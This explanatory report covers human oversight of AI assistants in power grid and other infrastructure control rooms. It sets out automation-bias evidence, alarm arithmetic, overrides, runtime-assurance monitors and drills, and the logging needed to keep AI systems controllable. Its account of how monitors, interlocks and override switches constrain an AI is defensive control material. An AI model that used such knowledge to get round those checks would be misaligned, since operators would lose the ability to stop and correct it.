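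A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person therefore does not always help, but outperforming both is a demanding standard for oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of increasing difficulty: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the pair outperforms both the person and the machine. An operator can be useful in the first two ways without achieving the third, particularly if the errors she catches are the dangerous ones.

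### What experiments have measured

The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

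Lay people show the same pattern on simpler tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images containing dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice whenever 60% of the cells were dark. People without AI misclassified 4% of those images, while people with AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if the researchers had warned them that it could make mistakes. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase, when the error rate was 15% with it and 24% without it. A warning in the provider's manual would therefore probably do little while the advice is on the screen.

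*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a series of face-matching experiments, found that participants' performance dropped steeply whenever the AI's prediction was inaccurate. Participants faced no consequences for wrong answers, which may have made them readier to agree with the AI.

Few published experiments appear to measure how often working grid, nuclear or rail operators catch a machine-learning model's errors. Even simulations of infrastructure often rely on students. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, for example, recruited 204 undergraduates to direct simulated air traffic. Students are an imperfect substitute for controllers. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students reported a greater impact of AI on their performance than experienced controllers did, and less experienced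 people were more willing to use it.

AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, could provide some of the missing evidence on whether supervisors notice AI errors. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP. The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios and has software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. It also has protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. These measures are useful, but an operator can trust a tool, find it easy to use and still miss its mistakes. The most useful result for an infrastructure owner would be the share of planted errors that professional operators caught.

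Until such results exist, it is hard to say whether control room operators would notice AI errors more or less often than the medical figures suggest. Grid operators are trained and know that a mistake can cause a blackout, so they may check more carefully than a volunteer sorting coloured cells. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, and an operator who sees one in only 1 of 200 has much less reason to stay alert.

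### Explanations, confidence displays and deciding first

Explanations have so far been disappointing as a way to help people see why an AI's advice is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants who made decisions about teaching. When the AI was incorrect and showed only its answer, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases and online participants in 75.5%. Both groups did significantly better with no AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions also misled people when they came with written reasoning or highlighted text. Tutors were significantly harder to mislead than online participants in several conditions, but not when the AI gave only written reasoning. A fluent argument may cancel out some of the advantage of expertise, though the lack of a significant difference in one experiment is weak evidence for that.

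*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested two ways of adding an analysis written by a language model to an AI's predictions about people's income or reoffending. Neither significantly changed accuracy or overreliance, which the paper defines as the share of the AI's wrong predictions that people accepted.

Explanations probably work better when they point to something a person can check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* studied this with 24 chest X-ray cases, 6 of which came with wrong advice. Looking at the evidence is only a step towards finding the error, but automation bias tends to make people skip it. The time of the Line B reading, shown on the operator's screen, would be an explanation of this kind.

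The benefits of confidence displays are also inconsistent, according to Sterz and colleagues. One promising variant, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set that contains the correct one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has one member, the system can proceed, and if it has several, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from such a set. If an assistant usually proposed one switching action but occasionally proposed three, the three would give the operator a reason to doubt. But the probability holds only if new situations resemble those on which engineers calibrated the system. An assistant that fails to detect that a reading is out of date could report high confidence in a bad recommendation, and an operator who trusts the display would then be less likely to check.

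Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't become an anchor, a starting point that draws attention towards whatever supports it. Sterz and her colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters anchoring, although users like such systems less. The face-matching researchers describe the evidence for this approach as preliminary.

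Deciding first would suit CAISO's outage reviewers, who could assess a random sample of requests before opening Genie's results. It is much less practical during an overload. If the operator needed only 3 extra minutes to work out her own solution, she would use 12 of her 15 minutes.

### 543 alarms for 45 errors

One remedy is a second program that warns the operator about doubtful recommendations. Suppose the hypothetical assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year, about 27 a day, and 50 of them are wrong. An operator who catches 70% of the errors stops 35 and misses 15. The company then installs a warning program that flags 90% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones.

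| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the tool's 543 alarms (8%) are real, even though the tool sounds accurate. Correct recommendations are so much more common than errors that mistakenly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than real ones.

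A flagged recommendation is still about 17 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. Investigating all 543 alarms at 4 minutes each would take 36 hours a year, compared with 667 hours for checking every recommendation. An operator who investigated every alarm and caught 70% of the errors that raised no alarm would let only one or two errors through.

She hears one or two alarms a day, but a real one only about every eight days. At any given moment, there is an 18% chance that the next 20 alarms, about two weeks' worth, will all be false, so she will probably start to dismiss them after a glance. She may also come to treat silence as proof that a recommendation is safe and stop checking the other 9,457. If she relies on the alarms entirely, she has to investigate at least 78% of them properly just to match the 35 errors she caught without the tool. If she investigates only half, about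 27 errors a year will get through, compared with 15 without the tool.

Catching more errors would do little to make the alarms credible, since only 9% of them would be real even if the tool flagged every error. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of correct recommendations would raise that share to 31%. A more accurate assistant would make the problem worse, because if it made 5 errors a year instead of 50, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

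A warning tool also needs data separate from the assistant's. If both use the same outdated reading for Line B, the tool will miss the assistant's error when the operator most needs a warning. Control room operators also have little attention to spare. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) already described alarm-driven supervision as struggling because operators can take in only so much information. Before adding an alarm, an owner should therefore ask which existing alarm it could replace.

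### Three layers of oversight

Much error detection can happen outside real-time monitoring. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer for individual outputs, a systemic layer for patterns over time and a compliance layer for rules and contracts. They apply this division to air traffic control, where AI can predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend new flight paths.

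| Layer | Who oversees | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Alerts and predicted paths, compared with radar, ground staff's alerts and the strips that record each flight's details | Accept, modify or override advice; disable a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Accepted and rejected advice, error trends and incidents, often in weekly or monthly reviews | Retrain the model, redesign the screen |
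| Compliance | Compliance officers and audit teams | Audit results, incident reports and gaps in the evidence | Demand evidence, require corrections, suspend a system |

One failure on the researchers' list is a recommended flight path that resolves one conflict between aircraft but creates another, which is the air traffic equivalent of the invented grid problem. The controller may notice the error by comparing the recommendation with other sources. At the systemic layer, developers can then examine logs of the wind estimates and aircraft performance data behind the prediction to find out whether the error was a one-off.

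In the electricity control room, one operator might refuse a recommendation in March because the reading for Line B looks odd, and a colleague might do the same in June. Neither would have reason to suspect a wider fault. An engineer who compares the year's refusals might find that most involve the same substation, whose data arrive late. The compliance layer would then make sure somebody repairs the connection.

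More layers of oversight do not always catch more errors. If two people each independently caught 70% of the 50 wrong recommendations, only 4 or 5 would get past both. If both relied on the same delayed reading, the second person would add almost nothing. People may also check less carefully because somebody else is checking. When Gaube and her colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. In air traffic control, they write, oversight can fail when responsibilities are unclear between controllers and supervisors.

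The air traffic example is a worked template by researchers with relevant expertise and does not report measurements from a particular control centre. It shows that the framework can organise the work, but nobody has yet shown that centres organised this way miss fewer errors. The case for the systemic layer is still strong, because some faults are visible only when many cases are examined together.

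### When every company's oversight works and the grid still suffers

The three layers together leave some risks uncovered if each company applies them only to its own AI. This is the main lesson of the RAND simulations in which grid performance fell as more participants used AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the simulations, uses "operators" to mean power generators, which choose how much electricity to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much customer demand to serve, rather than control-room staff.

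The researchers adapted an existing game-theory model in which one player at a time may change strategy. Players usually pick options with high payoffs but occasionally pick a poor one. Players with AI could consider every option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current one. The researchers varied how many generators and aggregators had AI, from one of each to twelve of each. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

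When few players had AI, total welfare climbed slowly to near its maximum. With more AI users it climbed faster, but more runs then fell into a much worse state. This happened because a player with AI occasionally made a very large wrong move that the next players often could not offset. Players without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small and easy for others to offset. RAND's summary says the players without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' moves, but in the model they mainly lack room to respond.

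The result depends on what the AI does. Tapia and colleagues also modelled AI that sped up decisions, made communications more reliable or chose the best option more consistently, and none of these caused the same decline. When they limited AI users to small moves as well, the system stayed stable, but welfare was below its highest level.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these simulations. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed. It only partly reproduced the original model's results, and some baseline runs fell into the bad state before any difference between players was introduced. The model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. In the decisive experiment, "AI" means only a wider choice of actions, so a person with the same choices could do the same damage.

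An extension of the invented case shows why the basic concern is still reasonable. Suppose all readings are fresh and Line B is carrying 850 MW. The operator's assistant recommends an action that will move 120 MW onto it. In the same minute, a neighbouring grid company's assistant recommends one that will move another 100 MW onto it. Both operators check the live reading, calculate safe loads of 970 MW and 950 MW respectively, and approve. Line B ends up carrying 1,070 MW, over its limit of 1,000 MW. Both operators supervised their own system properly, and either system would have scored full marks if tested alone.

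Somebody therefore has to monitor the combined effect, and the organisation that coordinates the wider grid is the most natural choice. Tapia and his colleagues suggest human oversight, limits on the AI's range of actions, or keeping AI to less critical positions. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report where they use AI, and that they create sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing AI before deployment. From these reports, a coordinator could at least learn how many assistants are acting on the same lines. A sandbox would need to run several companies' systems together, because testing them one at a time would again miss their combined effect.

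### Green's objection and how to test an overseer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and argued, from the evidence on human error, that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that requiring it anyway makes matters worse because it legitimises flawed systems. An agency can buy questionable software, assign someone to watch it and present the problem as solved. Green would require institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

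A grid company could easily fall into this pattern. Its engineers might know that the assistant sometimes uses old readings, but nobody pays for a faster data connection because, according to the risk assessment, "the operator will verify all recommendations". Gaube and her colleagues share much of this concern and warn that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control.

Green's argument is strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. It does not show that people are useless, and an operator who stops 35 of 50 errors should not be removed for missing the other 15. Engineers keep using protective relays that sometimes fail, but they measure how often the relays fail and design the rest of the system to allow for it. An owner can do the same with human oversight by planting errors in a simulator and counting how many the operators catch.

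Parts of such a test already exist. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes an air traffic simulation with three eight-minute phases: high automation, low automation, and high automation with malfunctions. The simulation keeps more than 15 aircraft in the sector on average and presents up to three conflicts at once, which is closer to a difficult shift than a quiet laboratory task. Sterz and her colleagues say that practising on planted errors may also make people better at finding them. Given what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about training, however, an owner should measure the improvement rather than assume it.

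The test needs enough errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If an operator catches 14 of 20, her score is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. Out of 50 real errors a year, she would miss about 27 at the low end of that range and 6 at the high end. If the control room's staff together catch 140 of 200, the range for the group narrows to roughly 63% to 76%.

A realistic error rate is harder to reproduce in a test. At the real rate of one error in 200, it would take 4,000 recommendations, nearly five months of the control room's normal workload, to present 20 errors. Making a quarter of the recommendations wrong, as in the chest X-ray study, would shorten the test, but operators would soon realise that something was going on and score better than they would at work. Planting a few errors in each routine simulator session during the year would give a more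 accurate figure.

The errors should also include both wrong recommendations and missing ones, since an operator may be good at rejecting bad advice but poor at noticing when advice is missing. Some should occur at night or during several simultaneous alarms. Testers also have to count the correct recommendations that operators refuse. If operators refused 2% of correct recommendations, the control room would turn down 199 good ones a year in order to stop 35 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the bad ones are.

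Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and Gaube and her colleagues acknowledge that such requirements are difficult to turn into criteria an auditor can apply. Before the test, the owner should therefore set a minimum rate for each kind of error and decide what will happen if operators fall short. Otherwise it will be easy to see a result of 70% and declare it good enough. If most operators miss the old reading on Line B, the company should first show the reading's age on the screen and test again. If they still miss it, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard against that error and rely on an automatic block instead.

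## Overriding the system and running without it

An operator who notices that the reading for Line B is out of date can still fail to prevent the second overload. She needs the authority to reject the assistant's advice, a control that works when the software malfunctions, a safe state to leave the grid in, and colleagues who can run it without AI. Afterwards, somebody has to decide when to put the assistant back into use. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override, the ability to stop or overrule the machine, from operational fallback, the ability to carry on with essential work afterwards. A stop button costs far less than the staff and equipment for a fallback, so a company is more likely to lack the fallback.

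### Authority to act without asking

North American grid companies have a clear duty to intervene. *Transmission Operations*, a NERC reliability standard, requires each "transmission operator" (the company, not an individual employee) to act to keep its area reliable, directly or by instructing others. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* places a matching duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee larger regions. A company that receives such an instruction must follow it unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. These duties contain no exception for cases where a company's AI assistant recommended something else.

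Because the duty rests on the company, the operator can act alone only if the company lets her. In the invented case, waiting 7 minutes for a manager's permission would extend her 9 minutes to 16, one minute more than Line A can tolerate. The company should therefore put her authority in writing, and managers should not be able to withdraw it informally during a shift.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires grid companies to use a systematic approach to training their operators. In *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), the federal regulator, FERC, extended the training rules to certain staff of transmission owners and power station companies, and to support staff. Companies must also verify that each operator can perform their tasks, a duty FERC had already approved in an earlier version of the standard. Bose, Podmore and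 Spanel quote a further requirement that companies responsible for operating limits whose violation could set off a wider collapse provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology.

The training programme starts from the company's own list of tasks that affect reliability. The standard does not mention working without an AI tool, so operators will practise it only if their company puts it on the list.

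### A control that does not depend on the AI

An operator can override an assistant that only advises by ignoring it. Overriding is harder when the system sends commands itself. Suppose a later version of the invented assistant is allowed to open breakers without approval. If its stop button is on its own screen, the button stops working when the screen freezes. If the button cancels only new decisions, commands already in the queue still go out. And if the operator closes a breaker by hand while the software still calculates that it should be open, the software may open it again.

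A better design puts the control outside the AI system. The operator's switch would withdraw the assistant's permission at the substation controller, which would then ignore the assistant's commands whatever the software did. The operator's own commands would stay in force until she released them. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on transferring control and verifying that a system is controllable. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. Engineers should test the switch on the real equipment after every update, because a change elsewhere in the network can open a second route for the assistant's commands.

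### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show how a working override can fail to protect people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The software involved, MCAS, followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

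Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. They could also cut power to the stabiliser's motor and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) reports that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it immediately. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. On the two accident flights and an earlier Lion Air flight with the same fault, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

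*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of a US House of Representatives committee, notes that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic. A single activation of MCAS could last about 9 seconds, so a pilot that slow would respond only after it had ended. Indonesia's investigators said the Lion Air crew had more difficulty understanding what was happening because the flight manuals and training did not cover MCAS.

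The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the wheel by hand. The flight data indicate that the motor later had power again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, which included managing their speed. Even if the NTSB is right, the override depended on a crew doing several difficult things correctly within seconds, so it gave much less protection than Boeing's assessment had assumed.

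On a power grid, delay can also make an override harder to use. Once a line has been out of service for some minutes, the electrical conditions at its two ends may differ so much that reconnecting it would be dangerous. The federal inquiry *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012) describes how operators expected to restore a major line quickly but could not, because the difference between its ends was too large. The cascading outage took 11 minutes and cut off about 2.7 million customers. In the invented case, "she can close the breaker again" is therefore a safe assumption only for a limited time, and engineers should work out how long.

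### Why stopping may be unsafe

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop that leaves the system in a safe state. For an industrial robot, that usually means standing still. A power grid has no equivalent, because supply must match demand at every moment. A state that is safe for one machine can also endanger others. During the Iberian blackout, Spanish power stations disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage higher on the rest of the grid.

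Suppose the autonomous version of the assistant relieves Line A in two steps. The first opens a breaker, which lowers Line A from 1,100 to 900 MW and raises Line B from 920 to 1,040 MW. The second closes another breaker, which brings Line B down to 950 MW. Both lines are then safe. But if the operator presses "stop" between the steps, Line B stays at 1,040 MW, above its limit of 1,000 MW.

The stop control could complete, reverse or freeze the sequence. Completing it makes sense if the operator has changed her mind about using the tool, but not if she suspects that its data are wrong. Reversing it sends the overload back to Line A. Freezing it gives her time to think, but Line B heats up in the meantime. No option is best in every case, so engineers have to choose one for each step in advance and show it on the stop control. Better still, they could allow only sequences in which every intermediate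 state is safe.

CISA advises owners to define a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour. It also advises them to add the ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. Otherwise, the operator on duty may be the first to work out what happens when the system stops partway through a task.

### Interlocks and runtime assurance

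Simpler technology can enforce some limits without anyone pressing a button. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. Railway interlockings, for example, have long prevented signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. An interlock around the assistant could block any command based on a reading more than ten seconds old. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a 2024 ISO and IEC report covers this kind of arrangement, with non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

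But an interlock only blocks actions, and blocking is not enough when doing nothing is also dangerous. If it rejects the assistant's plan for Line A, the line goes on overheating. The Simplex design adds a second controller that can act. Lui Sha explained it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the work in normal conditions, a simple one stands by, and a monitor decides which of them controls the equipment. Engineers now often call this approach runtime assurance. Its logic is short:

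1. The monitor calculates where the complex controller's next command would leave the equipment.
2. If the simple controller could still recover from there in time, the command goes through.
3. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller regains control only when conditions set in advance hold again.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but not the complex one. That makes the design attractive for AI, since nobody can test a learned model in every situation a grid might produce. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler second one based on the older 747.

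The monitor must switch before the limit, because recovery takes time:

hand over when time until harm ≤ time the fallback needs + safety margin.

The slower the fallback, the less time the AI system can be left in charge. In the invented case, the simple controller could order a power station to cut its output, reducing the flow on Line A by 20 MW a minute. Bringing the line from 1,100 to 1,000 MW would take 5 minutes. With a 2-minute margin, the monitor has to hand over to the simple controller when 7 of the 15 minutes remain, so the AI system has 8 minutes to solve the problem. If the power station can manage only 10 MW a minute, recovery takes 10 minutes and the AI system has 3.

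The same calculation affects the human operator, who needs 9 minutes. A monitor set to minute 8 would start the fallback while she was still doing her own switching. The company would have to let her cancel the fallback once Line A was safe, or find a faster power station.

Runtime assurance has its own weaknesses. Like a warning program, the monitor needs data separate from the assistant's. The simple controller can recover only if the power station is running and has output to reduce, which somebody has to check every day. A grid is also much harder to model than an aircraft, since maintenance and switching keep changing which lines are connected. Engineers can allow for this with wide margins, but then the monitor will often interrupt the AI unnecessarily, and managers will be tempted to relax its limits. Runtime assurance works best for a few known dangers with a tested remedy, such as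 an overload on a particular line.

### Whether people can still do the work

When the fallback is a person, their skills can weaken through lack of use, as Bainbridge observed and CISA warns. The most discussed direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they compared only procedures that doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool arrived and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

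The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The two groups of patients differed somewhat in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for several such factors, but others may remain. They did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. Given the sample size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the result as a contested first signal.

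A newer trial found no significant lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, not a significant difference. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss. Some of them performed few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

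Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore fade once people work unaided again. This is only partly reassuring for control rooms, because an AI failure interrupts routine use, which is closer to the Polish situation, and an operator with an overloaded line does not have weeks to recover her habits.

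Aviation has a longer record. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the evidence and cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total experience did. It also reports that pilots who rely on automation keep their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If the same is true of grid operators, they have more to lose than pilots, because their work is mostly diagnosis and judgement.

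There is little direct evidence from control rooms. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone) tried out ways to measure skill decay with only five military controllers. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared practice, testing and mental rehearsal as refreshers for 240 people who had learned a simulated process-control task. Such experiments help in designing refreshers, but their participants learned the task for the study and had not spent years leaving it to AI.

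The technology is also too new to show long-term effects. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI decision support in grid control rooms as still in its infancy. Before GridOptions, TenneT's operators devised all remedies themselves, so today's experienced staff learned to work without it. The larger problem may be that people who join later never acquire the skill. An owner who waits for evidence of skill loss among current staff would miss this problem.

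### Drills without the AI system

Some regulators already require people to keep practising. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter to stay active. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. These requirements are based on the amount of practice rather than performance, though reactor operators also take a yearly operating test.

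A drill for the invented assistant could take place in a simulator or on a quiet day in the real control room. In the simplest version, the organisers switch the assistant off and measure how long operators take to relieve an overload. Mail & Guardian proposes a harder version, in which the organisers leave the AI running but tell operators partway through that they can no longer rely on its advice. Before that, the organisers might make one data source unreliable, delay communications or make sensors give conflicting readings. The drill should show which decisions slow down, which need extra approval and which work has to stop. It should also show the smallest combination of people, information and procedures that still lets the company make essential decisions safely.

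If a control room's 30 operators each spend one 8-hour session a quarter in the simulator without the assistant, the drills take 960 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job, not counting trainers' time. Reviewing one day of outages takes CAISO around 40 analyst hours, so a fully manual day every quarter would take at most 160 hours a year.

Practising on the live grid is also less efficient, because operators would more often pay power stations instead of switching lines. If the assistant saves €20,000 a day, working without it one day a month costs €240,000 a year. Live drills also carry some risk, so companies should hold them in calm conditions and practise for storms in the simulator.

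These costs become harder to justify to a finance department as the AI improves. Gan and Gan show why by modelling an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker, and they compare three checkers. With the least informative one, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the best one, it detects 99.3% in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because it has stopped paying for practice. The managers in the model correctly calculate that human skill adds little while the checker works, and their expected costs fall. Requiring staff to detect at least half of all errors during any failure would raise those costs by about 15% with the best checker and would not raise them with the other two.

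These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real organisation, but the logic is convincing. The model also shows why promising to retrain people after a failure is inadequate. Suppose a company needs 10 operators who can work unaided, a tenth of those with the skill lose it each month, and new training takes four months to take effect. The company must start with 14 such operators to still have 10 just before the first newly trained ones are ready.

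During the failure, operators can partly compensate by acting on weaker suspicion. In the same model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% increases initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. A grid company could do this by running its lines further below their limits until operators have regained practice, though some of the resulting interventions would be unnecessary and expensive.

### Switching the AI back on

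Owners often plan how to stop an AI system but not how to restart it. CISA advises them to set thresholds for falling back to systems without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance and safety standards. Using the same threshold to suspend and restore the AI can make it switch off and on repeatedly. If the company suspends the assistant whenever a reading is more than a minute old, this would happen when a reading's age hovers around a minute. Requiring every reading to stay under 10 seconds old for an hour before the assistant returns would prevent this.

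Fresh data should not be enough to restore the assistant's full permissions. Mail & Guardian proposes reducing an AI system's authority in stages as doubts grow, from acting to advising to passing on data without interpretation, and restoring it only by deliberate decision. After the Line B error, engineers should find the cause, replay the incident with the corrected system, and let the assistant run for a while without showing its advice to operators. A named manager can then allow it to advise again, and later to act.

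The company will be under financial pressure to do the opposite, because each day without the assistant costs it the €20,000. It should therefore write the criteria before any incident, and the person who applies them should not be responsible for the congestion budget.

### The OECD's clause and the provider's cloud

Under Principle 1.4(b), mechanisms should exist to override, repair or decommission an AI system safely. The OECD's background note to the 2024 revision adds that this should happen "by human interaction", a phrase that is not in the principle itself. On that reading, a Simplex monitor alone would not satisfy the clause, because a person must also be able to intervene. The clause sets no minimum for drills or for how long an owner must be able to manage without AI.

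Repair often depends on the provider. A grid company can fix its own data connection to Line B, but it usually cannot retrain the model. Until the provider delivers a correction, the company needs a restricted mode or the last version it accepted to fall back on. If the model runs on the provider's servers, that version may no longer exist.

Decommissioning means taking a system out of service for good, and the OECD's definition of an AI system's lifecycle allows that decision at any point during operation. An owner should therefore be able to retire the assistant at any time, not just when the contract ends. To do so, the owner needs a list of the procedures and other software that use the assistant's output, a copy of the owner's data and settings in a usable format, and a working alternative. The alternative is the easiest of these to lose, for instance when the owner lets the licence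 for its old planning software lapse to save money.

Dependence on a cloud service complicates all three. CISA tells owners to ask whether a product can run on their premises or without continuous access to the provider's cloud. A storm that overloads several lines may also cut the connection, so the assistant could become unavailable when operators have the most work. The provider may have an outage, change the model or end the service. The company might also order the remote system to stop and be unable to confirm that it has, which is another reason to block commands at the company's own substations.

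If the AI controls equipment from the cloud, a local device should check for a signal from it every few seconds and switch to fixed settings when the signal stops. Running everything on site is not always better, because a small waterworks may have nobody who can maintain an AI system, and its own server may fail more often than a large cloud provider's. Such a waterworks could reasonably use a cloud service for advice, provided it occasionally disconnects the service for a shift and staff can still treat the water without it.

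## Logs, incident reports and audits

When an operator rejects a wrong recommendation in time, the grid shows no sign of the error. Unless somebody records the rejection, engineers will not know there is a fault to repair, and the next operator may accept the same advice. UNESCO and the OECD both call for traceability, but neither lists what an infrastructure owner should record.

### A record of one decision

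Suppose the alarm for Line A sounds at 14:02:00. The operator refuses the invented assistant's recommendation and orders a power station to cut its output instead. A usable record of her decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Alarm 14:02:00; recommendation on screen 14:02:20; decision 14:09:00 |
| AI identity | Switching assistant, account SA-01, permitted to advise only |
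| Model version | Model 4.2, settings of 3 March |
| Input data | Line A: 1,100 MW, measured at 14:02:10. Line B: 850 MW, measured at 13:50:20 |
| Recommendation | Open breaker 17. Predicted loads: Line A 900 MW, Line B 970 MW |
| Stated confidence | 99% |
| What the operator saw | Both predicted loads and the confidence, but not the age of the readings. At 14:05:30 she opened the live display for Line B, which showed 920 MW |
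| Decision | Operator 12 rejected the recommendation and ordered a power station to reduce output from 14:11:00 |
| Reason | "B already at 920, would go over 1,000" |
| Result | Line A back at 1,000 MW at 14:16:00, one minute before its time ran out. No customers lost power |

An engineer who reads this record can quickly see that the assistant used a figure for Line B that was 12 minutes old. Without the time of measurement, she could not tell an old reading from a faulty sensor. With the model version, she can check a repair by running the same inputs through the same model. The entry on what the operator saw also points to a fault in the screen, which hid the age of the readings.

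The confidence figure is most useful when checked across many recommendations. If 1,000 recommendations each have a confidence figure of 99%, about 10 of them should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, operators have been relying on an inflated number.

Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, a Polish guide to AI incidents, similarly lists what an investigator has to reconstruct: the data the AI received, its output, who saw it, how they interpreted it and what they did next. Much of this information is stored in different systems, so their clocks have to agree. In a collapse as fast as the Iberian one, a company clock that ran 30 seconds slow could lead investigators to mistake a cause for an effect.

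Storage space is a poor reason to record less. If each record takes up 5 megabytes, records of the assistant's 10,000 recommendations a year take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

### Why the AI system needs its own identity

CISA advises owners to set up logging that identifies the AI separately from ordinary machines and users. Suppose a later version of the assistant can open breakers, and the company lets it use the account of whoever is on duty. The substation's log will then list Operator 12 as having opened breaker 17 whether she or the software did it, and if the software did, she would have to prove that it was not her.

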